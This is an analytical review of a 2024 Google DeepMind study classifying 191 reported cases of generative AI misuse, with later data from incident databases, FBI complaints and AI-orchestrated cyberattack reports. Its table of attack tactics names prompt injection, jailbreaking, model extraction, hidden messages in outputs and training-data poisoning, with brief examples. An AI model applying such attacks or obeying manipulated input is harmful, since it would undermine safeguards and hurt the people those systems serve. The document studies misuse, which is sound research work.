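# Google DeepMind's 2024 study of generative AI misuse and its finding that most abuse is low-tech

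## How the study collected and classified cases of misuse

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request, usually from a short written instruction. From 2022 onwards, chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney made it available to anyone with a web browser, and some people soon used it for fraud, political fakery and sexual abuse. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) sorted 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The six authors worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats; and Google.org, the company's charitable arm. They concluded that most of the cases were low-tech, meaning that the people responsible needed little technical skill because they relied on features, such as voice cloning, that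 the tools offer to every user. A low-tech fake can still be convincing and do serious harm.

Much of the earlier research had been forecasting. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford and looked about five years ahead. It set out scenarios for attacks on computer systems, on people and buildings, and on political life. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that had used AI, so they reasoned mostly from what the technology might allow. Some of their predictions came true, including that software that copies a person's voice would open new ways of impersonating people. But such forecasts give little idea of which possible misuses people will take up. Marchal and colleagues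 studied what people were doing with generative AI, and how. Public databases of AI incidents already existed, but they thought these were too broad for this purpose and focused more on the resulting harm than on the method.

The study's definition of misuse builds on one from *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter, 2022). It covers the deliberate use of generative AI by a person or organisation to help with or carry out actions that may cause harm, as well as attacks on generative AI systems themselves. It excludes accidents and faults, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or giving a biased answer when nobody set out to make it do so.

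The definition requires the use to be deliberate but not the harm, so it is wider than it first looks. Brundage and colleagues had considered only people who intend to undermine someone's security. Marchal and colleagues also count a politician who clones his own voice to telephone voters in their native languages, people who have AI write their legal filings to save themselves the work, and security researchers who break into a model to show that it can be done. The wider definition brings in a good deal of everyday underhanded behaviour, which seldom takes much skill, and that alone probably tilts the sample somewhat towards a low-tech result.

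### Finding the cases

The researchers first drew up a provisional list of tactics from academic papers and reports on malicious uses of generative AI. A tactic is a specific thing someone does with or to an AI system. The researchers then gathered media reports to test and extend the list.

The researchers collected reports with a proprietary social listening tool, software that monitors what people post and publish about a subject. The tool covers millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and established news outlets. They also manually searched news sites and blogs for items published between 1 January 2023 and 5 March 2024. After they removed duplicates and anything outside the study's definition, 191 cases remained. They do not report how many cases came from each source, and because the tool is proprietary, an outsider could not easily repeat that part of the search.

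Two authors independently read every report and noted the tactics in it. They revised the categories as new patterns turned up and settled disagreements by discussion. This is a normal way to classify qualitative material, but researchers who use it often also publish a statistic for how closely the coders agreed before discussion. Marchal and colleagues give none, so readers cannot tell which categories were easy to apply and which needed discussion.

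A case in this dataset is closer to a news story than to a single act of misuse. One item cited in the paper covers a single fraudulent video call, while another covers the soaring popularity of "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from photographs of women and may have had many victims.

For the manual search, Marchal and colleagues combined keywords for the technology with keywords for misuse. The technology list includes "generative AI", "AI-generated", "deepfake" and product names such as GPT, Claude, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The misuse list includes words like "abuse", "harass", "victim", "attack", "malicious", "false" and "fake", along with some very general ones ("use", "content", "data"). Neither list contains "malware", "phishing" or "hacking".

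Unlike the other technology terms, "deepfake" names a typical product of misuse, the fabricated face or voice. A reporter who writes about a faked politician will almost certainly use the word, whatever software made the fake. No equivalent word exists for a criminal who writes malicious code with a chatbot, so the search would find that story only if the reporter named a listed product or used one of the generic phrases. The gap was not absolute, because words as common as "use" and "data" match nearly any article, and the published examples do include WormGPT, a chatbot that can write phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). But common words return far more articles than a few people can read, so the distinctive terms probably determined what the authors saw first. As a result, the sample probably contains too many faked people and too little malicious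 code, which is where one would look for technical skill. The size of this effect can't be estimated without knowing how many articles the search returned and how many the authors passed over.

### Tactics that use what the system is built to do

The study divides misuse into two main types, exploitation, which relies on what an AI system is built to do, and compromise, which attacks the system itself, its safeguards or its training data. Five of the ten exploitation tactics involve realistic depictions of people.

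Marchal and colleagues separated the five by asking whether the output shows a real or invented person, whether the depiction is static or interacts in real time, and how someone uses it. They chose these questions because the answers matter to the trust and safety teams who police online services. Marchal and Xu add in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (2024) that teams across Google use the research to develop safeguards.

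The tactic is impersonation if the output shows a real person who appears to be acting or speaking, and appropriated likeness if it shows a real person in a fixed scene, such as a celebrity in a country she has never visited. Sockpuppeting uses an invented person who acts in the world, such as a fake activist with a social media account. The remaining two tactics are defined by their content. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual material that uses a real adult's likeness without consent, and child sexual abuse material is the equivalent for children. Both may involve impersonation, appropriated likeness or sockpuppeting, but the study gives each its own category because the damage is exceptional and because AI companies generally forbid such material however it is used.

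The questions do not separate the tactics cleanly. A recorded telephone message counts as impersonation, although it does not happen in real time. Faked clips of celebrities making racist remarks are also impersonation, but faked clips of voice actors reading out their own home addresses are appropriated likeness. Synthetic recordings in which dead shooting victims plead for gun control count as impersonation, while videos in which dead children narrate their own deaths count as sockpuppeting, even though that tactic is defined as involving invented people. These choices affect each tactic's count and rank, but not the combined figure for depictions of people, which includes all of these cases.

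Three more tactics involve realistic depictions of things other than people. Falsification means fabricating evidence, documents, places or events, as with AI-generated pictures that circulated as scenes from the Israel-Hamas war. Intellectual property infringement means using someone's work without permission. For example, one writer found a ChatGPT replica of their book on a rare subject for sale on Amazon. Counterfeit means imitating a brand or an original work and passing the copy off as real, as the makers of copycat versions of ChatGPT did.

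The last two exploitation tactics concern distribution. Scaling and amplification is using AI to produce or spread material in bulk, and targeting and personalisation is using it to tailor a message to a particular audience. A single case can involve several tactics. For example, someone who runs a network of fake profiles is normally sockpuppeting and amplifying, and Marchal and colleagues record both.

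### Tactics that attack the system

The study's text mentions eight compromise tactics, but its table lists nine and divides them into attacks on the model and attacks on the model's data.

| Target | Tactic | What the attacker does | Example from the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompt injection | Manipulates the text instructions to get output the system should not give | Users asked ChatGPT which problematic websites to avoid, and got a list of them |
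| Model | Adversarial input | Makes small changes to an input, often imperceptible, that cause errors | Researchers misled open-source models with altered images and sounds |
| Model | Jailbreaking | Bypasses or removes the model's safety restrictions | Researchers trained one language model to jailbreak others |
| Model | Model diversion | Repurposes an existing model, often a freely available one | FreedomGPT, an uncensored chatbot |
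| Model | Model extraction | Obtains the model's design or internal parameters | A proof-of-concept attack on ChatGPT |
| Model | Steganography | Hides a message inside the model's output | Secret messages in AI-generated media |
| Data | Poisoning | Corrupts the data on which a model trains | Researchers planted false memories in the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 |
| Data | Privacy compromise | Exposes private information from the training data | Samsung banned ChatGPT on company devices after a leak |
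| Data | Data exfiltration | Obtains the training data itself | Researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT |

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in ordinary usage. Marchal and colleagues distinguish them by extent. An injection usually misdirects the model in a single query, while a jailbreak aims to disable its safety mechanisms altogether. The distinction between attacks on models and attacks on data is not obvious either. *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024) groups steganography and model extraction with attacks on data, and the Samsung example is hard to read as an attack on training data.

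The researchers recorded the tactics in each case and, where the report gave enough detail, the people involved, their goals, their targets and the tools. They did not rate how much skill a case required. Their finding that most abuse is low-tech rests on the division between exploitation and compromise, and on their own reading of the reports. That division is an imperfect measure of skill. A competent hacker who has a chatbot help write targeted malware is exploiting the system's normal abilities, and the researchers list exactly that use under scaling and targeting. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak that a stranger posted on Reddit has compromised a system, even though doing so takes no skill.

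### Goals and strategies

The study defines a goal as what the person misusing the system was mainly trying to achieve. It sorts goals into sixteen categories, including one for unclear cases. Nine are adversarial, among them fraud, harassment, cyberattacks, terrorism and extremism, and child exploitation. Five are "not inherently adversarial": swaying opinion, making money, gaining reach, subverting the powerful, and parody. Research is the only goal the study describes as benevolent.

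News reports rarely establish why someone misused AI, so Marchal and colleagues describe their coding of goals as an "educated guess" from the context in each report. They accept that a person may have several goals, but recorded only the one they took to be primary. If a man makes sexual images of a celebrity and sells them, for example, they classify the case under profit and do not record any wish to humiliate her.

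A strategy is a recurring combination of a goal, a tactic, a use of AI and a target. In celebrity scam advertisements, for example, the goal is fraud, the tactic is impersonation, and the scammer uses a famous face to promote a fake investment. Some strategies appear under more than one goal. Defamation counts as opinion manipulation when the victim is a politician and as harassment when the victim is a private individual. Because each strategy includes a goal, a mistaken guess about the goal also makes the strategy classification wrong.

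The study's list of goals has no category for biological or chemical weapons, so the published figures cannot show how many cases involved them, or whether any did. Coders would presumably have filed a report of someone seeking a chatbot's help with a pathogen under terrorism, or under research if it was a test. There may have been no such cases, but the missing category does not establish that. Surveillance and market manipulation both have categories, yet neither has any entries in the study's tally of tactics by goal.

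### Coding the Biden robocall

The January 2024 robocall that imitated President Joe Biden is a useful example for the classification scheme because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, later reconstructed it in detail. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a political consultant named Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The acquaintance, a street magician, made the voice with software from the website of ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, and sent back two versions at 10:13. He received $150. On Sunday evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. The message included "malarkey", a favourite Biden word, and told them to save their vote for November.

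The recording depicts a real person who seems to be addressing the listener, so the tactic is impersonation, and Marchal and colleagues use this call as their example of it. The medium is audio, the goal is opinion manipulation, and the strategy is voter suppression, in which someone impersonates a politician to give misleading information about an election. Much of the operation needed no AI and so is not coded. Kramer had the calls display the telephone number of a prominent local Democrat's household, and the FCC fined him $6 million under a law against false caller ID. The dialling needed no AI either, so the tactic of scaling and amplification does not apply, even though thousands of people got the call.

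Kramer's goal is in doubt. He testified at his trial that he had meant the call as a warning about unregulated AI (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). On that account, the case would belong under research, the goal that Marchal and colleagues class as benevolent. He had told the press much the same on 26 February 2024, about a week before the manual search closed, so the coders could have seen both interpretations of his goal. The FCC found that he intended to deceive voters. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression in June 2025, but his lawyers had also argued that the state's law did not cover a primary the national party had not sanctioned, so the verdict need not mean that jurors believed his explanation. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, won a default judgment against him in a civil suit, but he never appeared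 in that court, so his explanation was not tested there.

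## What the 191 cases showed

Marchal and colleagues recorded 249 tactic counts across the 191 cases, one for each tactic in each case. Exploitation accounted for 219 counts (88%) and compromise for the other 30.

| Tactic | Tactic counts | Share of the 249 counts | Share of the 191 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 55 | 22% | 29% |
| Scaling and amplification | 34 | 14% | 18% |
| Sockpuppeting | 31 | 12% | 16% |
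| Falsification | 29 | 12% | 15% |
| NCII | 22 | 9% | 12% |
| Appropriated likeness | 20 | 8% | 10% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 11 | 4% | 6% |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 4% | 5% |
| Targeting and personalisation | 5 | 2% | 3% |
| Counterfeit | 3 | 1% | 2% |
| All compromise tactics | 30 | 12% | at most 16% |

The last column is derived from the published counts and does not appear in the paper. Each tactic counts only once per case, so 55 counts of impersonation mean 55 cases.

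The five tactics that depict people make up 137 of the counts, or 55%. Impersonation mostly involved sound and video, while sockpuppeting relied more on the pictures and text used in fake profiles. The study's separate tally of media counts a tactic once for each medium involved, so it comes to 258 for the exploitation tactics alone.

### Shares of tactics, not of cases

The paper presents its main percentages as shares of "reported cases", but they are shares of the 249 instances of tactics it counted. For example, it gives opinion manipulation as the goal in 27% of cases. That figure is 66 divided by 249, or 26.5%, and the 66 are tactics in the opinion-manipulation cases, not cases. The Decoder's *AI-powered opinion manipulation emerges as the biggest threat of generative models* repeated the percentages for opinion manipulation, profit and fraud as shares of cases.

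The published figures do not allow a similar correction for goals, because some cases involve more tactics than others. If opinion-manipulation cases matched the overall average of 1.3 tactics per case, the 66 counts would come from about 51 cases, and the 27% figure would be right. But they may not match it, because a case of faked grassroots support usually adds two counts, one for sockpuppeting and one for amplification, while a celebrity scam advertisement adds only one.

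Twenty of the 66 counts are for impersonation, and each of those must be a different case, so between 20 and 66 cases (10% to 35% of the dataset) involved opinion manipulation. By the same reasoning, between 22 and 45 cases involved fraud. Opinion manipulation was probably the more common goal, but the published counts do not prove it because the two ranges overlap.

The main finding still holds after the correction. The 30 compromise counts can come from at most 30 cases, so at least 161 of the 191 (84%) involved no attack on an AI system, which is close to the paper's "nearly 9 out of 10."

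### What people were trying to do

Opinion manipulation was the goal in 66 recorded uses of a tactic, profit in 51 (20.5%), fraud in 45 (18.1%), research in 37 (14.9%) and harassment in 16 (6.4%). Every other goal had fewer than ten, including parody with four and cyberattacks with three.

The main strategies for manipulating opinion were disinformation, defamation and astroturfing (faking popular support). In one disinformation case, a fake Vladimir Putin declared martial law. Defamation cases included a fabricated recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, that appeared on the first day of the party's conference. In an astroturfing case, many fake accounts defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit.

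The paper's own counts do not support its statement that most cases in the dataset involved emotionally charged images of divisive subjects such as war and economic decline. The authors classify such images as falsification, which they recorded only 14 times under opinion manipulation.

People who wanted to make money often ran content farms, which produce cheap material in bulk, such as AI-written books to sell on Amazon or web articles to attract advertising. Others sold sexual deepfakes of celebrities or charged to "undress" women in photographs. Eleven of the 22 counts of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) fall under profit and eight under harassment. In the harassment cases, which included bullies passing around fake nudes of high school students, all the victims of sexual imagery were female.

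Impersonation accounts for 22 of the 45 fraud counts. Scammers impersonated celebrities in advertisements, as well as relatives in distress and senior colleagues. One such scam cost a company about $25 million. The study does not name the victim, but Fortune (2024) identified it as Arup, a British engineering firm.

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, explains how the fraud worked. An employee in Hong Kong received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Everyone else in the meeting was fake, according to a police officer quoted by HKFP (2024). The fraudsters had made the video in advance from public footage, so the people on screen could not respond to anything the employee said. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further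 payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and about a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiry.

### Three meanings of "low-tech"

The authors conclude that "low-tech, easily accessible misuses" were common. A reader could take this to mean that few people attacked AI systems, that misuse required little skill, or that it did little harm.

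The study's best-supported finding is that attacks were rare. Of the 30 compromise counts, 28 were research demonstrations. Excluding research cases, 210 of the 212 counts were exploitation. The two exceptions were Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to damage any model that trains on them, and FreedomGPT, an uncensored chatbot.

Even so, the count of two jailbreaks is probably too low. The authors acknowledge that jailbreaks may happen without publicity, and the NCII cases suggest how the study could have missed them. A news story about a fake nude describes the picture and the victim but may not include the maker's prompt. 404 Media, a technology news site whose articles were among the study's sources, points out that some people do get past safeguards with clever prompts, yet the authors recorded no jailbreak in any NCII case. Their research category also looks too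 broad, because it contains both cases counted as privacy compromise, even though their published example of that tactic is Samsung's ban on ChatGPT after a leak.

The claim about skill is only an inference, but some individual cases support it strongly. The magician who made the fake Biden recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). He was not a complete beginner, since he had spent a few years building computer programs and experimenting with AI, but he said anyone could learn the method on YouTube.

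Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, ran a similar test after the video-call fraud. He told the World Economic Forum in *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that he had made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software. It was not very convincing, and he presumably knows more about software than most people. The fraudsters' task was technically easier in one respect, because a recording does not have to respond in real time.

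The fraudsters still had to choose an employee who could move the money, invent a reason for secrecy, have five bank accounts ready and leave the meeting before anyone expected an answer. Most of this took the ordinary skills of a con artist. Greig called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of Arup's systems. Marchal and Xu use the case to illustrate the misuse of consumer-level tools, which is plausible, although the Hong Kong government's account does not identify the software.

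Other kinds of exploitation require some technical skill. Some people who make NCII download image models and run them on their own computers, which is harder than typing a request into a website. Misuse outside the exploitation category can also take little skill, and the paper's own example of prompt injection used only an ordinary sentence. Exploitation therefore seems a reasonable proxy for low skill in cases involving voice clones and fake pictures, which dominate this dataset, but a poor one for cyberattacks, which are almost absent from it.

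The study does not claim that low-tech misuse does little harm, and its counts could not show this, because the Arup fraud counts the same as a parody. Hong Kong police records show how much financial losses can differ between cases of the same general type. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the police identified 21 deepfake clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, and they had received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. In the same period, Arup lost HK$200 million through one fake meeting.

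### Misuse that may break no rules

Some of the misuse was not plainly malicious and, in the authors' view, did not explicitly breach the AI tools' terms of service. Much of it came from political campaigns that did not disclose their use of AI. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff filled her campaign website with invented positive news stories. Campaign staff in Argentina made pictures of their presidential candidate as a soldier in battle. This group of cases also includes content farms and synthetic voices of dead shooting victims.

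Marchal and colleagues worry that as fakes accumulate, voters who cannot tell real portrayals from manufactured ones may come to distrust both. A politician caught on tape can then dismiss the recording as a fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The paper cites an Indian politician who said that scandalous audio clips of him were deepfakes. These harms are plausible, but the study did not measure them.

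The authors also do not say how many cases stayed within the rules, which depends on the tool each person used. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies 30 AI developers had in April 2024, soon after the study's period ended. Twenty-six explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, but only nine banned political content and four banned plagiarism. Most of the developers would therefore have allowed an honest but undisclosed campaign video. The sheriff's invented news stories are a harder case, because a ban on disinformation could cover them.

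OpenAI and Anthropic were stricter than most and prohibited political campaigning. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), OpenAI banned a developer that built a chatbot "clone" of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. The DeepMind study lists AI callers that talk to voters on a candidate's behalf as a form of political outreach, and a campaign that built one on OpenAI's model would have risked a ban too. OpenAI's current *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a campaign to draft a speech for a person to deliver, but prohibit robocalls, mass messaging and public campaign chatbots.

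Misuse that takes little technical skill can also break a provider's rules. ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden voice, prohibited the unauthorised use of a person's voice. When the magician demonstrated his method to NBC News, he used a reporter's voice to stay within those terms. ElevenLabs had already closed his account by then, but only after the calls had gone out.

Undisclosed AI has since become a regular part of American campaigning. By September 2026, researchers had found at least 164 political advertisements that used AI, backed by nearly $80 million in spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Sixty-nine per cent carried no AI disclaimer, and no federal law required one. The count includes advertisements that AI only enhanced, so it does not show how many were deceptive.

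### What the news reports left out

Marchal and colleagues expected their sources to favour sensational incidents and those that directly affect what people see and hear. They thought covert misuse, such as using AI to disguise malicious code, was probably underrepresented, partly because companies may keep such incidents to themselves. They also describe the dataset as a snapshot. Most cases involved models that take text prompts, and the researchers expected new patterns once people could also prompt models with images and video.

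These biases mostly tilt the results toward the low-tech finding. A faked celebrity makes a better news story than disguised code and probably took less skill to produce. The authors call for companies to share anonymised records of misuse, as the aviation industry does with safety data.

404 Media agreed that news reports distort the picture, but thought the authors had misjudged how. It argued that NCII is underreported despite all the coverage, because editors hesitate to write about pornography and each story represents far more abuse than reporters can count. Its example was one person who made 53,190 non-consensual images of celebrities and earned money from them through Patreon, a subscription site. This appears to be the case in 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon*, which describes events in May 2024, too late for the dataset. But the same problem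 affects the cases in the dataset. A later Daily Dot report concerned a single exposed database with 93,485 images from one "nudify" app.

The two views can both be true, since newspapers could cover NCII more readily than malware and still miss nearly all of it. NCII accounted for 22 of the 191 reported cases, or about one in nine. That figure doesn't measure NCII's share of all AI misuse or of all victims.

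404 Media's other main criticism was that much of the harm comes from tools working as designed. It wrote that nothing in ElevenLabs's software stops a user from cloning a colleague's voice. That fits the high count for exploitation, and the study also notes that many common misuses depend on qualities, such as photorealism, that developers are trying to improve. But 404 Media went too far when it applied the study's remark about unbroken terms of service to the vast majority of the harms, because the remark was about newer, lower-level forms of misuse. Fraud and sexual imagery, which AI companies commonly prohibit, account for 74 of the 249 counts.

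The site also objected that the paper contains little about Google's own part in building and promoting these tools. Its main example was Google's AI search summaries, which had included advice to eat glue. The study's definition of misuse excludes product faults like that one. The study still has a conflict of interest, because Google employees chose the definition and coded the cases.

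## What later records of real misuse show

The press reports used in the DeepMind study end in March 2024. Since then, other researchers, the FBI and companies that investigate cyberattacks have published their own counts of AI misuse. Some of these records have the same gaps as the original study, while others cover crimes that the press seldom reports.

### Incident databases

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University studied 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. These public databases collect reported AI harms, mostly from news stories that experts and members of the public submit. The researchers recorded one or more causes for each incident.

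Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents (40%). Li and colleagues attributed only 19 to vulnerability to adversarial prompting, in which a user words a request to make the model misbehave, and 13 to safety features that failed or caused new problems.

These categories differ from the DeepMind study's exploitation and compromise. Li and colleagues define malicious use by the user's intent to harm others, so a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a scam counts under both malicious use and adversarial prompting. Their 499 incidents also include accidents, which the DeepMind study excluded. The totals still allow a rough comparison. At least 166 of the 198 malicious incidents (84%) involved neither adversarial prompting nor a safety failure, even if every incident of those two kinds was malicious and none overlapped. The DeepMind study's counts also give a minimum of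 84% for cases without an attack on an AI system. The match is partly coincidence, and both figures depend on reporters mentioning how someone got the output.

Li and colleagues also found a possible reason jailbreaks are so scarce in stories about sexual imagery. Whenever they could identify the "nudify" tool in an incident, its makers had built it on an openly available model, such as Stable Diffusion. The developer of such an app needed some skill, but its many users didn't, presumably because the developer had already dealt with any safeguards.

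MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers all kinds of AI and uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database. In November 2026, its largest category was malicious actors, and the vast majority of those incidents were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake video. The tracker's developers say the language model agrees with the consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they had not yet published the supporting article.

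The two analyses do not independently confirm the 2024 finding, because they share a database whose contributors depend heavily on the press, and some of the same cases probably appear in all three datasets. Like the DeepMind researchers, Li and colleagues suspected that the press overreports sensational cases such as deepfake impersonations. Their study does ease the concern about Google's conflict of interest, since coders outside the company, using their own categories, also found far more ordinary misuse than attempts to trick models.

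### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports directly from victims, so its figures can include scams that no newspaper would cover. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of about one million complaints that year were AI-related. They involved losses of $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses.

The FBI applies this label to complaints "reporting AI-related information", whatever the crime, so the count depends largely on what victims noticed or suspected. It could include people who wrongly blame a deepfake, and it probably misses those who never realise that a chatbot wrote their online lover's messages.

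| Selected crime types | AI-related complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Technical support scams | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Malware, ransomware, botnets, data breaches and SIM swaps | 144 | $6.3 million |

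The last row adds up the five crimes that the FBI groups together as cyber threats.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the money. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to produce thousands of slightly different conversations and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse fake schemes. Marchal and colleagues would have coded the conversations as scaling and the videos as impersonation, two of the three most common tactics in their study.

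Cyber threats account for only 144, or about 1%, of the 13,496 AI-related complaints for which the FBI lists a type of crime. But the same five crimes are also rare among all complaints with a listed type, with or without AI, at 1.3%. Companies may report an intrusion to an FBI field office instead of filing a complaint, and a firm that finds malware on its network often can't tell whether AI helped to write it. The complaints are therefore good evidence that AI-assisted fraud is widespread, but they don't reliably measure how much hackers use AI.

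The FBI thinks the true total is higher. Investment scams of all kinds cost victims more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between that figure and $632 million as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. It may well be right, but the gap doesn't prove it, because many of those scams may have used no AI. The figures also don't measure how much harm AI adds beyond what the same criminals could have done without it. For example, a scammer who used a chatbot to improve his English might have taken the money anyway.

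beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The AI estimate therefore appears to be the FBI's number scaled up for unreported crime. If so, it is no better evidence of AI's involvement than the FBI's original label.

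### Political fakes, fraud and sexual imagery

Opinion manipulation was the most frequent goal in the DeepMind study's tactic counts. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues instead that the main harms from deepfakes come from sexual imagery made by the victims' peers, calls that use cloned voices, and frauds that play on people's emotions. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) concerned face swaps and talking-head videos of the kind used to fake public figures. Only one concerned sexual imagery of private individuals.

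To measure the harms themselves, Raza combined FBI reports, figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material), the AI Incident Database, surveys of victims, and prominent news stories. These sources count different things, so Raza claims only to show the direction and rough size of the problem.

The evidence on sexual imagery is the strongest. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, a wave of sexual deepfakes in August 2024 affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. The two problems differ somewhat. Raza classifies the abuse videos as peer-made imagery, but the videos analysts find online may not come from classmates. Better video generators probably also explain much of the increase in videos.

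The fraud evidence has more serious problems. Raza writes that the FBI has flagged incidents involving synthetic media since 2022 and that such complaints have risen more than tenfold. But the FBI's three-year comparison for complainants over 60 marks the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024, so the label used in 2025 can't show a trend. Raza also cites the FBI for losses "in the billions", but the FBI's AI-related total for 2025 was under $0.9 billion. Raza describes voice-clone calls as the fastest-growing deepfake harm by financial loss, but victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses to AI "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Some business and investment frauds also use cloned voices, but nobody has separated out those losses.

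Raza found no documented case of a fake video deciding a national election in 2024. The political fake most likely to have had influence was an audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 election. This is consistent with the DeepMind study, which counted attempts to sway opinion but did not measure whether they worked.

So it is hard to say that misuse has shifted away from politics. Raza compares what researchers prepared for with what happened, not early misuse with later misuse. Sexual imagery has clearly grown, and fraud is very common. But some of the apparent change since 2024 arises because later records measure victims and money, while Marchal and colleagues counted tactics in news stories.

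### Attacks in which AI does the work

Records of cyberattacks are less reassuring. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database at hackingincidents.ai, listed 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credible sources suspected they had. Daniel Miessler, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, created the database. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he says he built the site over a few weeks and invites corrections because he expects to have missed some attacks and got others wrong.

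| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"Attack work" means AI carried out at least part of the operation itself. In the other cases, it assisted a person, for example by writing an email or cloning a voice. Of the 92 attacks in the third column, AI ran 25 on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, with a person still involved.

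Each entry is graded on the evidence that the attackers used AI. An entry is "confirmed" (146 of the 289) if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has evidence such as account records or recovered prompts. It is "strong" (110) if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that appears to come from a language model. The remaining 33 are "suspected", usually because the evidence is thin or second-hand. A confirmed entry can still exaggerate how much the AI did. Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers.

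Miessler counts a broad range of incidents as cyberattacks. All five entries in the database for 2023 involve a cloned voice or a fake face, and the only one for January 2024 is the Arup video-call fraud, so the early entries look much like the fraud cases in the DeepMind study. But five entries for February 2024 each concern a hacking group that used ChatGPT. These entries fall within the study's search period, yet Marchal and colleagues recorded only three tactic counts for cyberattacks. They may have treated several groups as one news story, but the gap still supports the suspicion that their search undercounted hacking.

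The number of recorded attacks may have risen partly because security firms now look for signs of AI and have commercial reasons to announce them. This explains the change in the share less well. An attack run by AI would have been big news in 2024, so a bias towards novelty should have produced more such reports that year, but there were none. Some may have taken place that year without anyone noticing.

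Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the case that drew most attention. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic's investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The AI Incident Database entry on the case includes an Ars Technica story about researchers who questioned Anthropic's claim that the attack was 90% autonomous.

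That document is a threat report, an AI company's account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. The company can see what users asked its model to do, which journalists and police seldom can, but not what the same people did with a rival's model or one they ran on their own computers. It also chooses which cases to publish.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a shift from AI as an assistant to AI as an orchestrator, which plans and carries out the successive steps of an intrusion. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI either orchestrated the intrusion or directly executed attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one operation, intruders broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.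 Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work in the intruders' further thefts of login credentials.

Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked them because they were notable and new. They show that such operations happen, but making up most of a hand-picked set doesn't show how common they are.

A broader Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67 per cent of them used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware. Anthropic found that the highest-risk users differed from the others by having AI direct an attack from step to step without human intervention. This sample is larger and less selective, but it contains only hackers, so it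 can't be compared with the DeepMind study's mixture of fraud, politics and pornography.

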